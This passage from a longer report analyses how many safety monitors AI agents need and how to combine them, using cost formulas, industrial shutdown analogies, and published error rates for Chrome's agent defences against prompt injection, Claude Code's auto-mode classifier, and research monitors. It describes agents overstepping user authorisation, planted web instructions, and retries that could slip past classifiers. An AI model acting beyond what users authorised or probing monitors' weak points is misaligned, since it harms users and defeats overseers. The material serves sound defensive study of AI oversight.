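p₁ⁿ − βp₂ⁿ.

Both terms shrink as n grows, but the second shrinks faster. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives (p₁/p₂)ⁿ = β ln p₂ / ln p₁, and therefore

n = ln(β ln p₂ / ln p₁) / ln(p₁/p₂).

For the monitors in the example, p₁ is 0.98 and p₂ is 0.2. If a miss costs $2,000, a false alarm costs $2 and the base rate is one in 1,000, β is almost exactly 1 and the formula gives n = 2.75. Comparing two monitors with three confirms that three is best. If the cost of a miss rises a hundredfold to $200,000, β is 100 and n is 5.65, so the number of monitors only doubles, to six.

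The number grows so slowly because each monitor removes 80% of the misses that remain, while the needless blocks it adds hardly decline. Each further monitor therefore needs a β about five times as high (p₁/p₂ = 4.9) to justify it:

| Monitor | Worth adding if β exceeds | Cost of a miss, in needless blocks, at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.025 | 25 |
| Second | 0.12 | 122 |
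| Third | 0.60 | 600 |
| Fourth | 2.9 | 2,900 |
| Fifth | 14 | 14,000 |
| Sixth | 71 | 71,000 |
| Seventh | 346 | 346,000 |

β depends on the base rate as much as on the harm. If harmful actions become ten times rarer, β falls to about a tenth, and one or two fewer monitors are worth their cost. Sah and Stiglitz state this as a general result: a better portfolio of projects calls for fewer levels.

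Better monitors can raise or lower the best number of monitors. If each monitor missed 5% of harmful actions instead of 20%, two would be enough at β = 1. If each flagged 0.5% of harmless actions instead of 2%, the best number would rise to four, because each added monitor would cause fewer false alarms.

The same test works on measured error rates. In Yang's first set of actions, the judge cut misses by 4.6 percentage points and raised false positives by 6.7 points, so it was worth adding if β exceeded about 1.5. In the larger set, β had to exceed only about 0.4. These thresholds may be too high, because Yang counts warnings as false positives.

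A monitor that isn't worth adding under any-can-block may still be worth adding under a different rule. *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems* (Sah, 1990) gives an exact formula for the best number of approvals to require from n identical, independent screeners. Requiring all n approvals is best only if β is at least (p₁/p₂)ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂), which is also the value of β at which the nth monitor becomes worth adding under any-can-block. At β = 1, adding a fourth monitor under any-can-block raises the cost of errors from $133 to $158 per 1,000 actions. If the developer instead requires two flags out of four, the cost falls to $59. This assumes all four monitors can recognise the same harms.

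### Running costs and delay

Monitors also cost money to run. Sah and Stiglitz show that a higher cost per evaluation reduces the best number of levels. If each check costs e, the objective keeps its form but β becomes

b(H − e/(1 − p₂)) / ((1 − b)(C + e/(1 − p₁))).

With a false-positive rate of 2%, e/(1 − p₁) is fifty times the cost of a check, so even cheap checks can affect how many monitors are worth running. At two cents a check, β falls from 1 to about 0.67, and the third monitor is still just worth adding. At four cents, β falls to 0.5 and two monitors are better than three. At that price, checking nearly every action costs as much as needlessly blocking 2% of them at $2 each.

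Checking in sequence saves evaluations because later monitors don't check actions that an earlier one has blocked. Three monitors in sequence make an average of 1.24 checks on each harmful action and 2.94 on each harmless one. Since nearly all actions are harmless, this saves only about 2% of checks. But if each check takes two seconds, a harmless action waits almost six seconds in sequence and only two if the monitors run at the same time, a difference of about 13 minutes over 200 actions. Sah and Stiglitz likewise find that hierarchies cause the longest delays and committees, whose members all evaluate a project at once, the shortest. A sequence therefore makes sense mainly when the later checks are expensive or an early monitor blocks a large share of actions.

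### Shared errors

The calculations so far assume independent errors. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, drop that assumption from Sah and Stiglitz's model by giving each screener's score an individual part and a part shared by all screeners. They prove that any positive correlation on bad projects makes a hierarchy accept a larger share of them than p₂ⁿ, so the formula overstates the protection that extra monitors give.

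They also collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks, such as judging whether a program was correct. The underlying scores of models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. For monitors that each miss 20% of harmful actions, this means a correlation of about 0.37 between their misses, close to the 0.39 that Kohli measured on another task.

Shared errors reduce both the benefit of a second monitor and the needless blocks it adds. If two monitors' misses have a correlation of ρ, and so do their needless flags, then the drop in misses and the rise in needless blocks are each 1 − ρ times what they would be under independence. The second monitor still saves money when β is above 0.12, but at ρ = 0.39 the net saving falls from $281 to $171 per 1,000 actions. The running cost stays the same, so a monitor that only just paid for itself under independence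 no longer does.

With more than two monitors, the best number depends on why they miss the same actions. The following examples keep each monitor's overall miss rate at 20% and assume that needless flags remain independent:

- If no monitor can recognise a tenth of harmful actions, and misses are independent on the rest, the best number falls from three to two at β = 1 and from six to four at β = 100. Extra monitors can't help with the harm that is left.
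- If a fifth of harmful actions are hard, as in the earlier example, and each monitor misses 80% of these, the best number rises to four at β = 1 and to 27 at β = 100. Each extra monitor still catches a fifth of the hard actions that remain.

Twenty-seven monitors would block 42% of harmless actions, which no user would accept. A developer in that position should look for one monitor that is good at the hard actions instead of adding more of the same kind.

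Li and Hai also tested how much it helps to account for these correlations. For committees of fixed size, they used half of the test items to choose how many approvals to require and measured the losses on the other half. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the number based on how much loss each type of error causes, while wrongly assuming independence, reduced the average to 52.50. Including the correlations reduced it further to 50.77. So most of the gain came from weighing the two types of error, even though the correlations changed the chosen number in about 41% of cases. They didn't test the choice of how many models to include, for which the examples above suggest that correlations matter more.

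### When the stakes are uncertain

Developers rarely know β well. Harmful actions are too rare to estimate their base rate precisely, and developers can only guess how much damage the worst ones would do. But the best number of monitors depends on the logarithm of β, so a tenfold error in β changes that number by only about 1.5.

Even so, a wrong number can be expensive, especially if it is too low. If a miss costs $2,000, three monitors are best, and using six raises the cost of errors from $133 to $228 per 1,000 actions. If a miss costs $200,000, six are best, and using three raises the cost of errors from $241 to $1,717. This favours adding monitors when in doubt, but only up to a point, because six monitors block 11% of harmless actions and the calculation leaves out running costs and the users who would switch the monitors off.

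Li and Hai suggest working with a range for β. Each option's expected loss rises in a straight line as β increases, so a developer can find where the lines cross and see which option is best in each part of the range. In the example, using three monitors is best for any β between 0.60 and 2.9, so a developer who is confident that β lies in that range doesn't need a more exact estimate. If the developer's range is wider, the crossing points show which estimates would change the decision.

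### Why industrial plants pay for a third sensor

Refineries and chemical plants face the same problem with automatic shutdown systems, in which a controller closes valves when sensor readings, such as pressure, become dangerous. Engineers call a shutdown without real danger a spurious trip. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either sensor can shut the process down, as under the any-can-block rule. A two-out-of-three arrangement requires at least two sensors to agree.

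The trade magazine PTQ (2024) compares the arrangements with simplified formulas, meant for illustration only:

| Arrangement | Spurious trips per year | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 | 1% |
| One-out-of-two | 0.02 | 0.013% |
| Two-out-of-two | 0.0001 | 2% |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.0003 | 0.04% |

Moving from one-out-of-two to two-out-of-three cuts the rate of spurious trips by a factor of more than 60. It also triples the chance of failing when needed, though this is still only a twenty-fifth of a single sensor's. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, explain the difference by counting the faults each arrangement tolerates. With one-out-of-two, the system still works if one sensor fails to respond, but a single false reading shuts down the process. Two-out-of-three tolerates one fault of either kind.

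A third sensor is often cheap compared with a needless shutdown. Cenosco's *SIS Spurious Trip Calculator*, a software tool for plant designers, marks the extra equipment as justified if its return on investment reaches 15%. According to its handbook, most users apply the tool to sensors, which are relatively cheap to upgrade from one-out-of-two to two-out-of-three.

Shutdowns also carry risks. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) lists lost production, human errors during restarts, and a loss of trust that can lead operators to bypass the safety system. Lundteigen and Rausand add the hazards of starting up again and the strain on equipment. Partly for these reasons, IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems, requires designers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for each safety function. Ye reports that engineers often ignore this requirement because they concentrate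 on the chance that the system will fail when needed. Developers of AI agents could likewise set a maximum rate of needless blocks for each ensemble before choosing its monitors and its rule.

Shared faults limit the benefit of the third sensor. In Ye's formulas, the one-out-of-two arrangement has twice the spurious trip rate of a single sensor. The two-out-of-three rate is roughly a single sensor's rate multiplied by the share of false readings with a common cause. If that share is a tenth, the two-out-of-three system in the table has about 0.001 spurious trips a year instead of 0.0003. That is still a twentieth of the one-out-of-two rate.

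Language models share far more of their errors than sensors do. When Li and Hai ran the same model several times on the same items, the median correlation between the runs' underlying scores was 1.00. A majority vote of three runs was hardly better than a single run, so three runs of one model are a poor substitute for three sensors.

Plants also combine different rules in one system. In Ye's example, two of three pressure sensors must agree before the controller acts, but either of two valves can then stop the flow. A developer could similarly require two of three general-purpose classifiers to agree before blocking an action, while letting a fixed rule or a person block it alone.

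## How do working systems keep the veto and cut needless blocks?

Two widely used AI agents mix their rules much as those plants do. In Google's Chrome browser, several monitors can each stop the agent's action alone, while others only make the agent ask the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier blocks an action only if a quick check and a slower one agree, but a deny rule can block it on its own. Both systems also try to make needless blocks less disruptive.

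### Chrome's layers

In January 2026, Google launched auto browse, a Chrome feature that lets its Gemini model open websites and click on a user's behalf, for example to compare airline and hotel prices for a family trip (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026). The month before, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explained how the browser would check the agent's actions. The main threat is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions for the agent in a web page, for example in a user review. An agent that follows them might make a payment or leak the user's data.

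The design has five layers:

| Layer | What it checks | What happens after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| User Alignment Critic | Does the action serve the user's goal? | Chrome stops the action and the agent replans |
| Site limits | Is the site relevant to the task? | The agent cannot act on the site |
| URL check | Is a web address that the model wrote a known, public one? | Chrome does not open it |
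| Prompt-injection classifier | Does the page contain text meant to steer the agent? | Chrome prevents actions based on that text |
| User confirmations | Is the step sensitive, such as a payment? | The agent asks the user |

Each of the first four can stop an action on its own, so they follow the any-can-block rule. The fifth only escalates the action to the user, who can then refuse it.

The User Alignment Critic is a separate Gemini model that runs after the agent has planned its next action. It receives a description of the action but none of the web content, so text planted in a page can mislead the agent without directly reaching the critic. The two may still share some errors because Google built both on Gemini. Having less context also makes it harder for the critic to recognise an unusual action as harmless. When the critic rejects an action, it sends the agent the reason, and the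 agent forms a new plan. After repeated failures, the agent can return the task to the user.

To limit which sites the agent can use, Google designed two lists for each task, one of sites the agent may only read and one of sites where it may also click and type. A separate component, also shielded from web content, decides which sites go on each list. Google began with a simpler version that has only the second list. Parker explains that the right balance is hard to find before seeing how the limits affect people's tasks, and that Google will tune them to reduce "unnecessary friction". Until Google adds the read-only list, Chrome lacks some of the planned protection against leaks between sites.

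Fixed rules require the agent to ask the user before it opens a listed sensitive site, such as a bank or medical service, or signs in with a saved password. For purchases, messages and other consequential steps, a model may have to recognise that the step is sensitive, and Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause". Because the agent asks for confirmation, the user can dismiss a false alarm with a click and the task can continue.

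Parker gives no error rates for any of these layers. Their narrow scope should limit needless blocks, since a check on web addresses shouldn't stop a click. But nobody outside Google can tell from the design how often the layers together block harmless actions.

Google extended the agent's reach during 2026 and kept the same basic design. In July, its assistant Gemini Spark gained access to Chrome and the user's signed-in accounts, but sensitive actions still need the user's approval, according to Sood (2026) in *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome*. Auto browse also required approval for sensitive actions when it reached India in October, according to Kanchwala in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* For companies, Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, describes a further veto through rules that block both employees and agents from transferring sensitive data.

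In November, Chromium engineers proposed limits for a different group of agents, those that control a browser through WebDriver BiDi. This protocol was meant for software testing and gives a program almost unlimited control. As Europa Press' *Google propone un sistema de permisos en Chrome para restringir las acciones* (2026) explains, an agent in a "restricted session" would have to request access to particular sites and commands. The proposal is at an early stage, and its permission to click on a page does not distinguish ordinary buttons from ones that delete information. A developer relying on that permission alone would have to block every click, including harmless ones, or allow deletions too.

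### Auto mode's two stages

Claude Code's auto mode has fewer vetoes than Chrome and relies more heavily on one classifier. Most actions never reach it. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without review, and also edit files inside the project, because the user can inspect and undo those edits through version control. The classifier reviews riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, in two stages:

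1. A model answers yes or no to whether the action should be blocked, without reasoning first. Its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking. If it answers no, the action runs.
2. If it answers yes, the same model looks at the same material again, this time with instructions to reason carefully. Claude Code blocks the action only if the second answer is also yes.

The pair therefore follows the all-must-flag rule. The second stage can only remove blocks, so it can never catch a harmful action that the first stage missed. It takes little compute because its slow reasoning runs only on the few actions that the first stage flags.

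In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for the pair:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents | Needless blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real "overeager" actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reversed about 95% of the first stage's needless flags, but it also reversed 11% of the correct flags on overeager actions and 4% of those on data leaks. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a password it happened to find.

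The 17% is the least certain of these figures because it comes from about nine misses in 52 examples, which is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The set is small because Anthropic can add an example only after an agent attempts something dangerous in a real session and someone notices. The synthetic set is much larger, but it contains only one kind of harm, and Anthropic generated the attempts on purpose.

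In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without agreeing to overwriting the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. The messages are hard to drop because they show what the user consented to, which prevents needless blocks. When Anthropic removed them, misses fell to their lowest level, but the classifier blocked things that users had plainly requested. Adding the agent's explanations and the output of its tools made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Anthropic leaves both out partly so that the agent's explanations cannot lead the classifier to approve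 an action it should block.

### When a block costs only a retry

When auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code returns the denial to the agent with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. Anthropic calls this deny-and-continue. With this approach, a needless block usually requires only one retry.

Retries add risk because an agent that persists with a harmful aim gives the classifier another chance to miss it with each attempt. At a miss rate of 17%, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time if the misses were independent. The true figure is probably lower, since the same classifier would be judging similar actions. Partly to limit this risk, a session returns to manual approval after three denials in a row or 20 in total.

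Cheap retries also weaken the case for the second stage. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful. On the overeager set, the second stage raises the miss rate by 10.4 percentage points and lowers the rate of needless blocks by 8.1 points, so it reduces the total cost of errors only if a miss does less harm than about 780 needless blocks. If each needless block wastes $2 of an engineer's time, that limit is about $1,560 per miss. If each block leads only to a five-cent retry, the limit is $39, and many deleted files are worth more than that.

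Needless blocks accumulate over a session. In 200 reviewed actions, the first stage alone would make about 17 needless blocks, and both stages together would make fewer than one. At the first stage's rate of 8.5%, a harmless session would reach the limit of 20 denials after about 235 reviewed actions on average, compared with 5,000 at the combined rate of 0.4%. Without the second stage, long tasks would keep returning to the user, which auto mode is meant to avoid.

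### More context for the same classifier

A developer can also improve the monitor rather than accept more of one error to reduce the other. Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository contains unsaved work and whether it is public, because an upload that is routine in a private repository can be a leak in a public one.

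Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, shared and unshared, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this is not the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points. In a separate comparison with human testers, auto mode missed 11% of dangerous commands.

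All of Apollo's test cases were attacks, so the results cannot show whether the changes also raised the rate of needless blocks. Anthropic's August announcement gives no new figure to compare with the 0.4%. It says that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included at least one denial, but that figure includes both needless and justified blocks.

### A veto over fewer actions

Both Chrome and Claude Code limit which actions a monitor reviews. If a monitor checks only 5% of harmless actions and needlessly flags 10% of those, it adds at most half a percentage point to the ensemble's false-positive rate. Skipping a harmful action causes the ensemble to miss it only if this monitor would have caught it and no other monitor does.

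*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) measured how often a system blocked harmful actions and how often it blocked harmless ones. The open-source system, OpenParallax, checks an agent's actions against fixed rules and then passes them to two detectors, either of which can block. One looks for known attack patterns, and the other is a classifier trained to recognise prompt injection. A language model judges cases the detectors leave open and can refer doubtful ones to a person. Fokou fed 280 harmful and 50 harmless actions directly to the monitors, so the test didn't rely on an agent misbehaving.

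When the classifier checked every type of action, the system blocked all 280 attacks but also 18 of the 50 harmless actions, or 36%. Fokou then sent seven types of action, such as writing files and sending email, to the language model instead of the classifier. The pattern detector still checked them. In this default configuration, the system blocked none of the harmless actions but missed three attacks, or 1.1%.

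The classifier had caused 14 of the 18 needless blocks with a reported confidence of 1.00, so raising its threshold would not have helped. It had been trained on text containing prompt injections, and ordinary emails and file contents resembled them closely enough to trigger it. The fix was to remove its veto over those actions, which it had not been trained to judge.

The other four needless blocks came from the language model, on shell commands that both configurations check in the same way. Fokou attributes the difference to the model's answers varying between runs. The bypass therefore accounts for a fall from 36% to about 8%, and the rest of the fall was due to chance. One of the three missed attacks was also a shell command, so the bypass probably explains only two of them.

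Even if the results are accurate, restoring the classifier's full veto would be hard to justify. It would lower the miss rate by 1.1 percentage points but raise the rate of needless blocks by 36 points. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the full veto is worthwhile only when a miss does at least about 34,000 times as much harm as a needless block.

The test found no needless blocks among 50 harmless actions, but the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, which would be far too high for an agent that takes hundreds of actions in a session. Fokou also added rules and attack patterns after early tests exposed gaps, so the system is likely to do worse on attacks that weren't used to develop it.

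### Asking or revising instead of blocking

Where a narrower veto reduces the number of flags, a graded response reduces what each flag does. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, present a monitor that reads an agent's whole plan before any of it runs. It applies nine fixed rules, searches the plan for things like passwords and sensitive file paths, and calculates a risk score between 0 and 1. Each violation has a severity, and the first line that applies decides the response:

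- two or more critical violations: block;
- one critical violation: block if the risk score is at least 0.75, otherwise ask the user;
- a high-severity violation: ask the user;
- a medium-severity violation: send the plan back to the agent for revision;
- a risk score of at least 0.70: ask the user;
- anything else: allow.

Any single rule can hold up a plan by reporting a violation of medium severity or above. The system blocks the plan outright only when there is a critical violation and a second signal, either another critical violation or a high score. Any-can-block therefore applies only to the decision to intervene, since refusing a plan requires something closer to two votes.

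On 128 synthetic plans, NEXUS chose the right one of the four responses 64% of the time, compared with 37% for a version that used only the rules. The gain came mainly from 35 plans that NEXUS correctly blocked because of the score, and that the rules alone would have referred to the user. This spared the user 35 questions but did not reduce needless blocks, since both versions flagged the same plans.

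The group also wrote a harder set of 200 plans that deliberately avoided the wording of the rules. This is how NEXUS responded:

| Correct response | Allowed | Blocked | Asked the user | Sent back for revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow (35 plans) | 19 | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| Block (71) | 6 | 30 | 35 | 0 |
| Ask the user (54) | 2 | 4 | 48 | 0 |
| Revise (40) | 15 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

If NEXUS had blocked every plan it flagged, it would have blocked 16 of the 35 harmless plans. It blocked only three because it could ask the user instead. But it also referred 35 of the 71 plans that it should have blocked to the user. If the user approved them all, 41 of the 71 would run, including the six that NEXUS allowed without asking.

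Revision may be the least burdensome response because it needs no person, but it never happened on this set. None of the 40 plans that called for it triggered a medium-severity rule, which Hossain and colleagues describe as a gap in their rules. Chrome and Claude Code avoid this problem by making revision the normal response to a block, so no monitor has to decide in advance that a plan can be repaired.

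A graded response cannot make up for a weak signal either. On AgentHarm, a public test in which harmful and harmless requests often involve the same tools, NEXUS flagged about 70% of the harmful cases and 68% of the harmless ones. The two kinds of cases differed in what the user wanted, but NEXUS received only the plan.

### Thresholds set from a tolerated error rate

Someone had to choose the thresholds in all these systems. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a way to derive the threshold from the false alarm rate a developer will accept. The paper's monitor scores a model's output for safety at every step and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below the threshold.

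To set it, the developer collects n harmless examples, each a complete conversation or solution, and picks a tolerated false-alarm rate ε. For any threshold, let k be the number of these examples that would set off an alarm at some step. The developer then uses the most sensitive threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 999 examples and a tolerated rate of 1%, up to nine may trigger an alarm. With fewer than 99, no threshold can meet the condition, even one that raises no alarms on them. The resulting false-alarm rate stays within ε on average over the possible sets of examples. A stricter version keeps the rate within ε with a probability the developer chooses, say 95%, but makes the monitor less sensitive.

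This suits any-can-block ensembles for two reasons. First, the limit applies to a whole session rather than to each action, so it already accounts for needless blocks adding up over 200 steps. Second, the ensemble's false-positive rate is at most the sum of its monitors' rates, so a developer could give each of three monitors a third of the 1% limit and keep the ensemble within 1% on average. Each monitor would then need at least 299 harmless sessions for calibration.

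The guarantee holds only while the agent's work resembles the examples. A new kind of project or a new model behind the agent could push false alarms above the limit, and the developer would have to calibrate again.

The method also doesn't guarantee a limit on misses once the developer has fixed the false-alarm rate, because misses depend on how good the underlying score is. In one of the group's tests, the score came from a model trained for the kind of harmful text being tested, and the monitor caught nearly all of it. In another, a general safety classifier scored conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers, and the monitor caught fewer than 80% of the harmful ones. Schirmer and colleagues worked with mathematical solutions and chats, so it is still an open question how well the method works on agents' actions.

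A developer can limit the miss rate instead, but that requires examples of harmful actions. With 52 examples, the number Anthropic had for overeager actions, the lowest miss rate the method could guarantee on average is one in 53, or about 2%. To get that guarantee, the developer would have to set a threshold sensitive enough to catch all 52 and accept however many harmless actions it also blocked.

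## How much human review does the rule need, and how good is that review?

Chrome and Claude Code send most blocked actions back to the agent, so people see only some of them. A company may instead want a person to check every block and release the harmless actions. It then needs enough reviewers for all the blocks, and they have to pick out the few correct blocks from many needless ones.

### The daily workload

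Suppose a company's agents propose 100,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. Three monitors each flag 0.1% of harmless actions, mostly different ones, so under the any-can-block rule they block about 0.3%, or 300 actions. Together they also catch 9 of the 10 harmful actions. Reviewers therefore receive about 309 blocks, of which 9 are correct, a precision of about 3%. At five minutes each, the reviews take about 26 hours, more than three full-time reviewers can do in a day.

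For any base rate b, miss rate M and false-positive rate F,

precision = b(1 − M) / (b(1 − M) + (1 − b)F).

Because so few actions are harmful, the review workload depends almost entirely on F. A fourth monitor that flags another 0.1% of harmless actions adds about eight hours of review a day, even if it catches no additional harmful actions. Catching the tenth harmful action would raise precision only from 2.9% to 3.2%. For half of the blocks to be correct, the three monitors together could make only 9 needless blocks a day, a false-positive rate of 0.009%.

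### Precision in StepShield

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measured both error rates on 216 records of coding agents at work. Language models wrote the records, drawing on 127 patterns of real incidents. In half of the records, the agent does something harmful, such as leaking data or deleting a database. Each monitor read a record one step at a time and could raise an alarm at any step. The precision figures below are calculated from the two error rates with the formula above. The 8.1% base rate is the share of harmful runs in the paper's larger test collection.

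| Monitor | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | Precision if 8.1% of runs are harmful | Precision if 0.1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 fixed rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 9% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 60% | 1.7% |
| o4-mini as judge | 88% | 0.9% | 90% | 9% |

If 8.1% of runs are harmful and either the fixed rules or a judge could stop a run, at most about 10% of the stopped runs would be harmful. The rules' false alarms alone would keep precision that low, even if the pair caught every harmful run.

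These figures are rough. The 0.9% for o4-mini comes from a single false alarm in 108 harmless runs, so the true rate could be five times as high. On a second, larger set of records, the GPT-4.1-mini judge caught only 62% of harmful runs and flagged 36.4% of harmless ones. At the same base rate, that lowers its precision from 60% to 13%. Felicia and colleagues trust the smaller set more, because the harmless runs in the larger one came from templates they had used to develop the detectors. The numbers will probably differ again for agents that do different work.

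An alarm in a harmful run can also flag a harmless action. More than three-quarters of the fixed rules' alarms came before the agent had done anything wrong. A reviewer who looked only at the flagged action would be right to release it, and the harmful action would come later. Precision is therefore lower per action than per run.

### Auditing the actions that ran

Reviewing blocked actions shows how many blocks were needless, but it can't reveal actions that the monitors wrongly allowed. Reviewers therefore also have to check a random sample of allowed actions.

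If a share p of the allowed actions is harmful, the chance that a random sample of N contains none of them is (1 − p)ᴺ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. So if reviewers find no harm in N samples, the 95% upper bound on the harmful share is about 3/N. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 samples, or 2,500 hours of review at five minutes per sample.

In the example, even 30,000 clean samples would not show that the monitors catch anything, because only one action in 10,000 is harmful before any monitor looks at it. To show that the monitors stop at least half of the harmful actions, the company would need a bound of 1 in 20,000, which takes 60,000 clean samples. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful action they see. If they recognise only a share s, the bound from N clean samples rises to 3/(sN).

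Limited review time is better spent on the actions that could do the most damage. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit with members in industry and academia, suggests basing the strength of monitoring on the stakes of an action, whether it can be undone, and how much freedom the agent has. For instance, handling financial data has high stakes, and deleting records or sending messages is hard to undo, while drafting a web page in a test environment has low stakes and is easy to undo.

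The same factors can guide an audit. Suppose the company can afford 120 reviews a day, or ten hours, and lets its agents retry after a block, so that nobody has to clear the whole queue. It might divide the reviews like this:

| Group | Actions per day | Reviews per day |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 309 | 40 |
| Allowed, high stakes and hard to undo | 1,000 | 60 |
| All other allowed actions | about 98,700 | 20 |

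After 50 days, reviewers have checked 3,000 of the high-stakes actions. If all were harmless, the upper bound on the share of high-stakes actions that are harmful is 1 in 1,000, or about one harmful action a day. Had the company spread the same 60 daily reviews evenly over all allowed actions, only about 30 of the 3,000 reviews would have covered high-stakes actions, and the bound would be about 100 harmful actions a day.

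The 20 reviews of other actions guard against sorting mistakes, since a routine-looking script may delete files. To estimate the day's total of harmful actions, the company has to weight each one it finds by the number of actions it represents. A harmful action found among the high-stakes reviews counts as about 17, and one found among the others counts as about 4,900.

### Recording every vote

If the program stops checking an action at the first flag, the company never learns what the remaining monitors would have decided. For example, if the fixed rules run first, the log records only their flag even when the classifier would also have blocked the action, so nobody can tell which monitor to loosen.

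The most useful figure is the number of actions that only one monitor flagged, because removing that monitor would let exactly those actions run. If reviewers check 100 of a monitor's sole blocks and find no harm, the monitor may not be worth keeping, although by the 3/N bound up to 3% of such blocks could still be correct. Collecting every monitor's vote on each action also shows how much the monitors' errors overlap on the company's own agents. For a slow or expensive monitor, it's enough to collect the missing votes on a random sample of blocked actions.

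### What 1,053 testers caught

The arithmetic so far assumes that reviewers are reliable. Anthropic tested this assumption before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic also ran the auto-mode classifier on the same commands.

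The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier caught 937, or 89%. The classifier alone caught 800, and the testers alone caught 6. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%) if either could block, but only 137 (13.0%) if both had to flag a command. Under the any-can-block rule, the person adds about half a percentage point to what the classifier catches alone. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and a person has to approve every action, the person would make one extra catch for every 175,000 prompts. Even at five seconds a prompt, each extra catch would take about 240 hours of review.

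The testers also caught 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed, where a second monitor would have helped most. Because of this overlap, a company that estimated its misses from the votes alone could get too low a number. The classifier alone caught 800 commands, the testers alone caught 6, and both caught 137. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 800 × 6 / 137, or 35 commands. They actually missed 110.

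Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates compare different people rather than the same people as they tired. For instance, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The study's testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistaken approval could not damage anything of theirs, so they may have cared less than a developer would about a real project. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it did not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the study. An outside group would have to repeat the experiment to establish how well the 13.6% figure applies to ordinary users.

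Anthropic's data from real use suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged for review, a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

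### What approval rates can show

According to Anthropic, users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in March 2026 and 97% by August. A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless, because if one prompt in 1,000 is for a harmful action, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

Anthropic found that when Claude Code presents a plan instead of a single command, users reject it 39% of the time, although many may simply want the work done differently. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes the harm partly to user review in 105 of 290 reports of agents harming files. In 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically,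 and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear. Such reports leave out the sessions in which a prompt prevented harm, so they can't show how often review works.

### Better evidence and more time

People can do much better than Anthropic's testers did. Felicia and colleagues had three security engineers read 100 of the harmful records step by step, looking for the first suspicious action, and reported a human detection rate of 95%. But the engineers had expertise, the whole history and a reason to expect trouble, and a user who wants to finish a task may have none of these.

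Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the prompt itself matters. In one of their cases, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv", which looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent built it from the raw invoices. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, with one of four displays:

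| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
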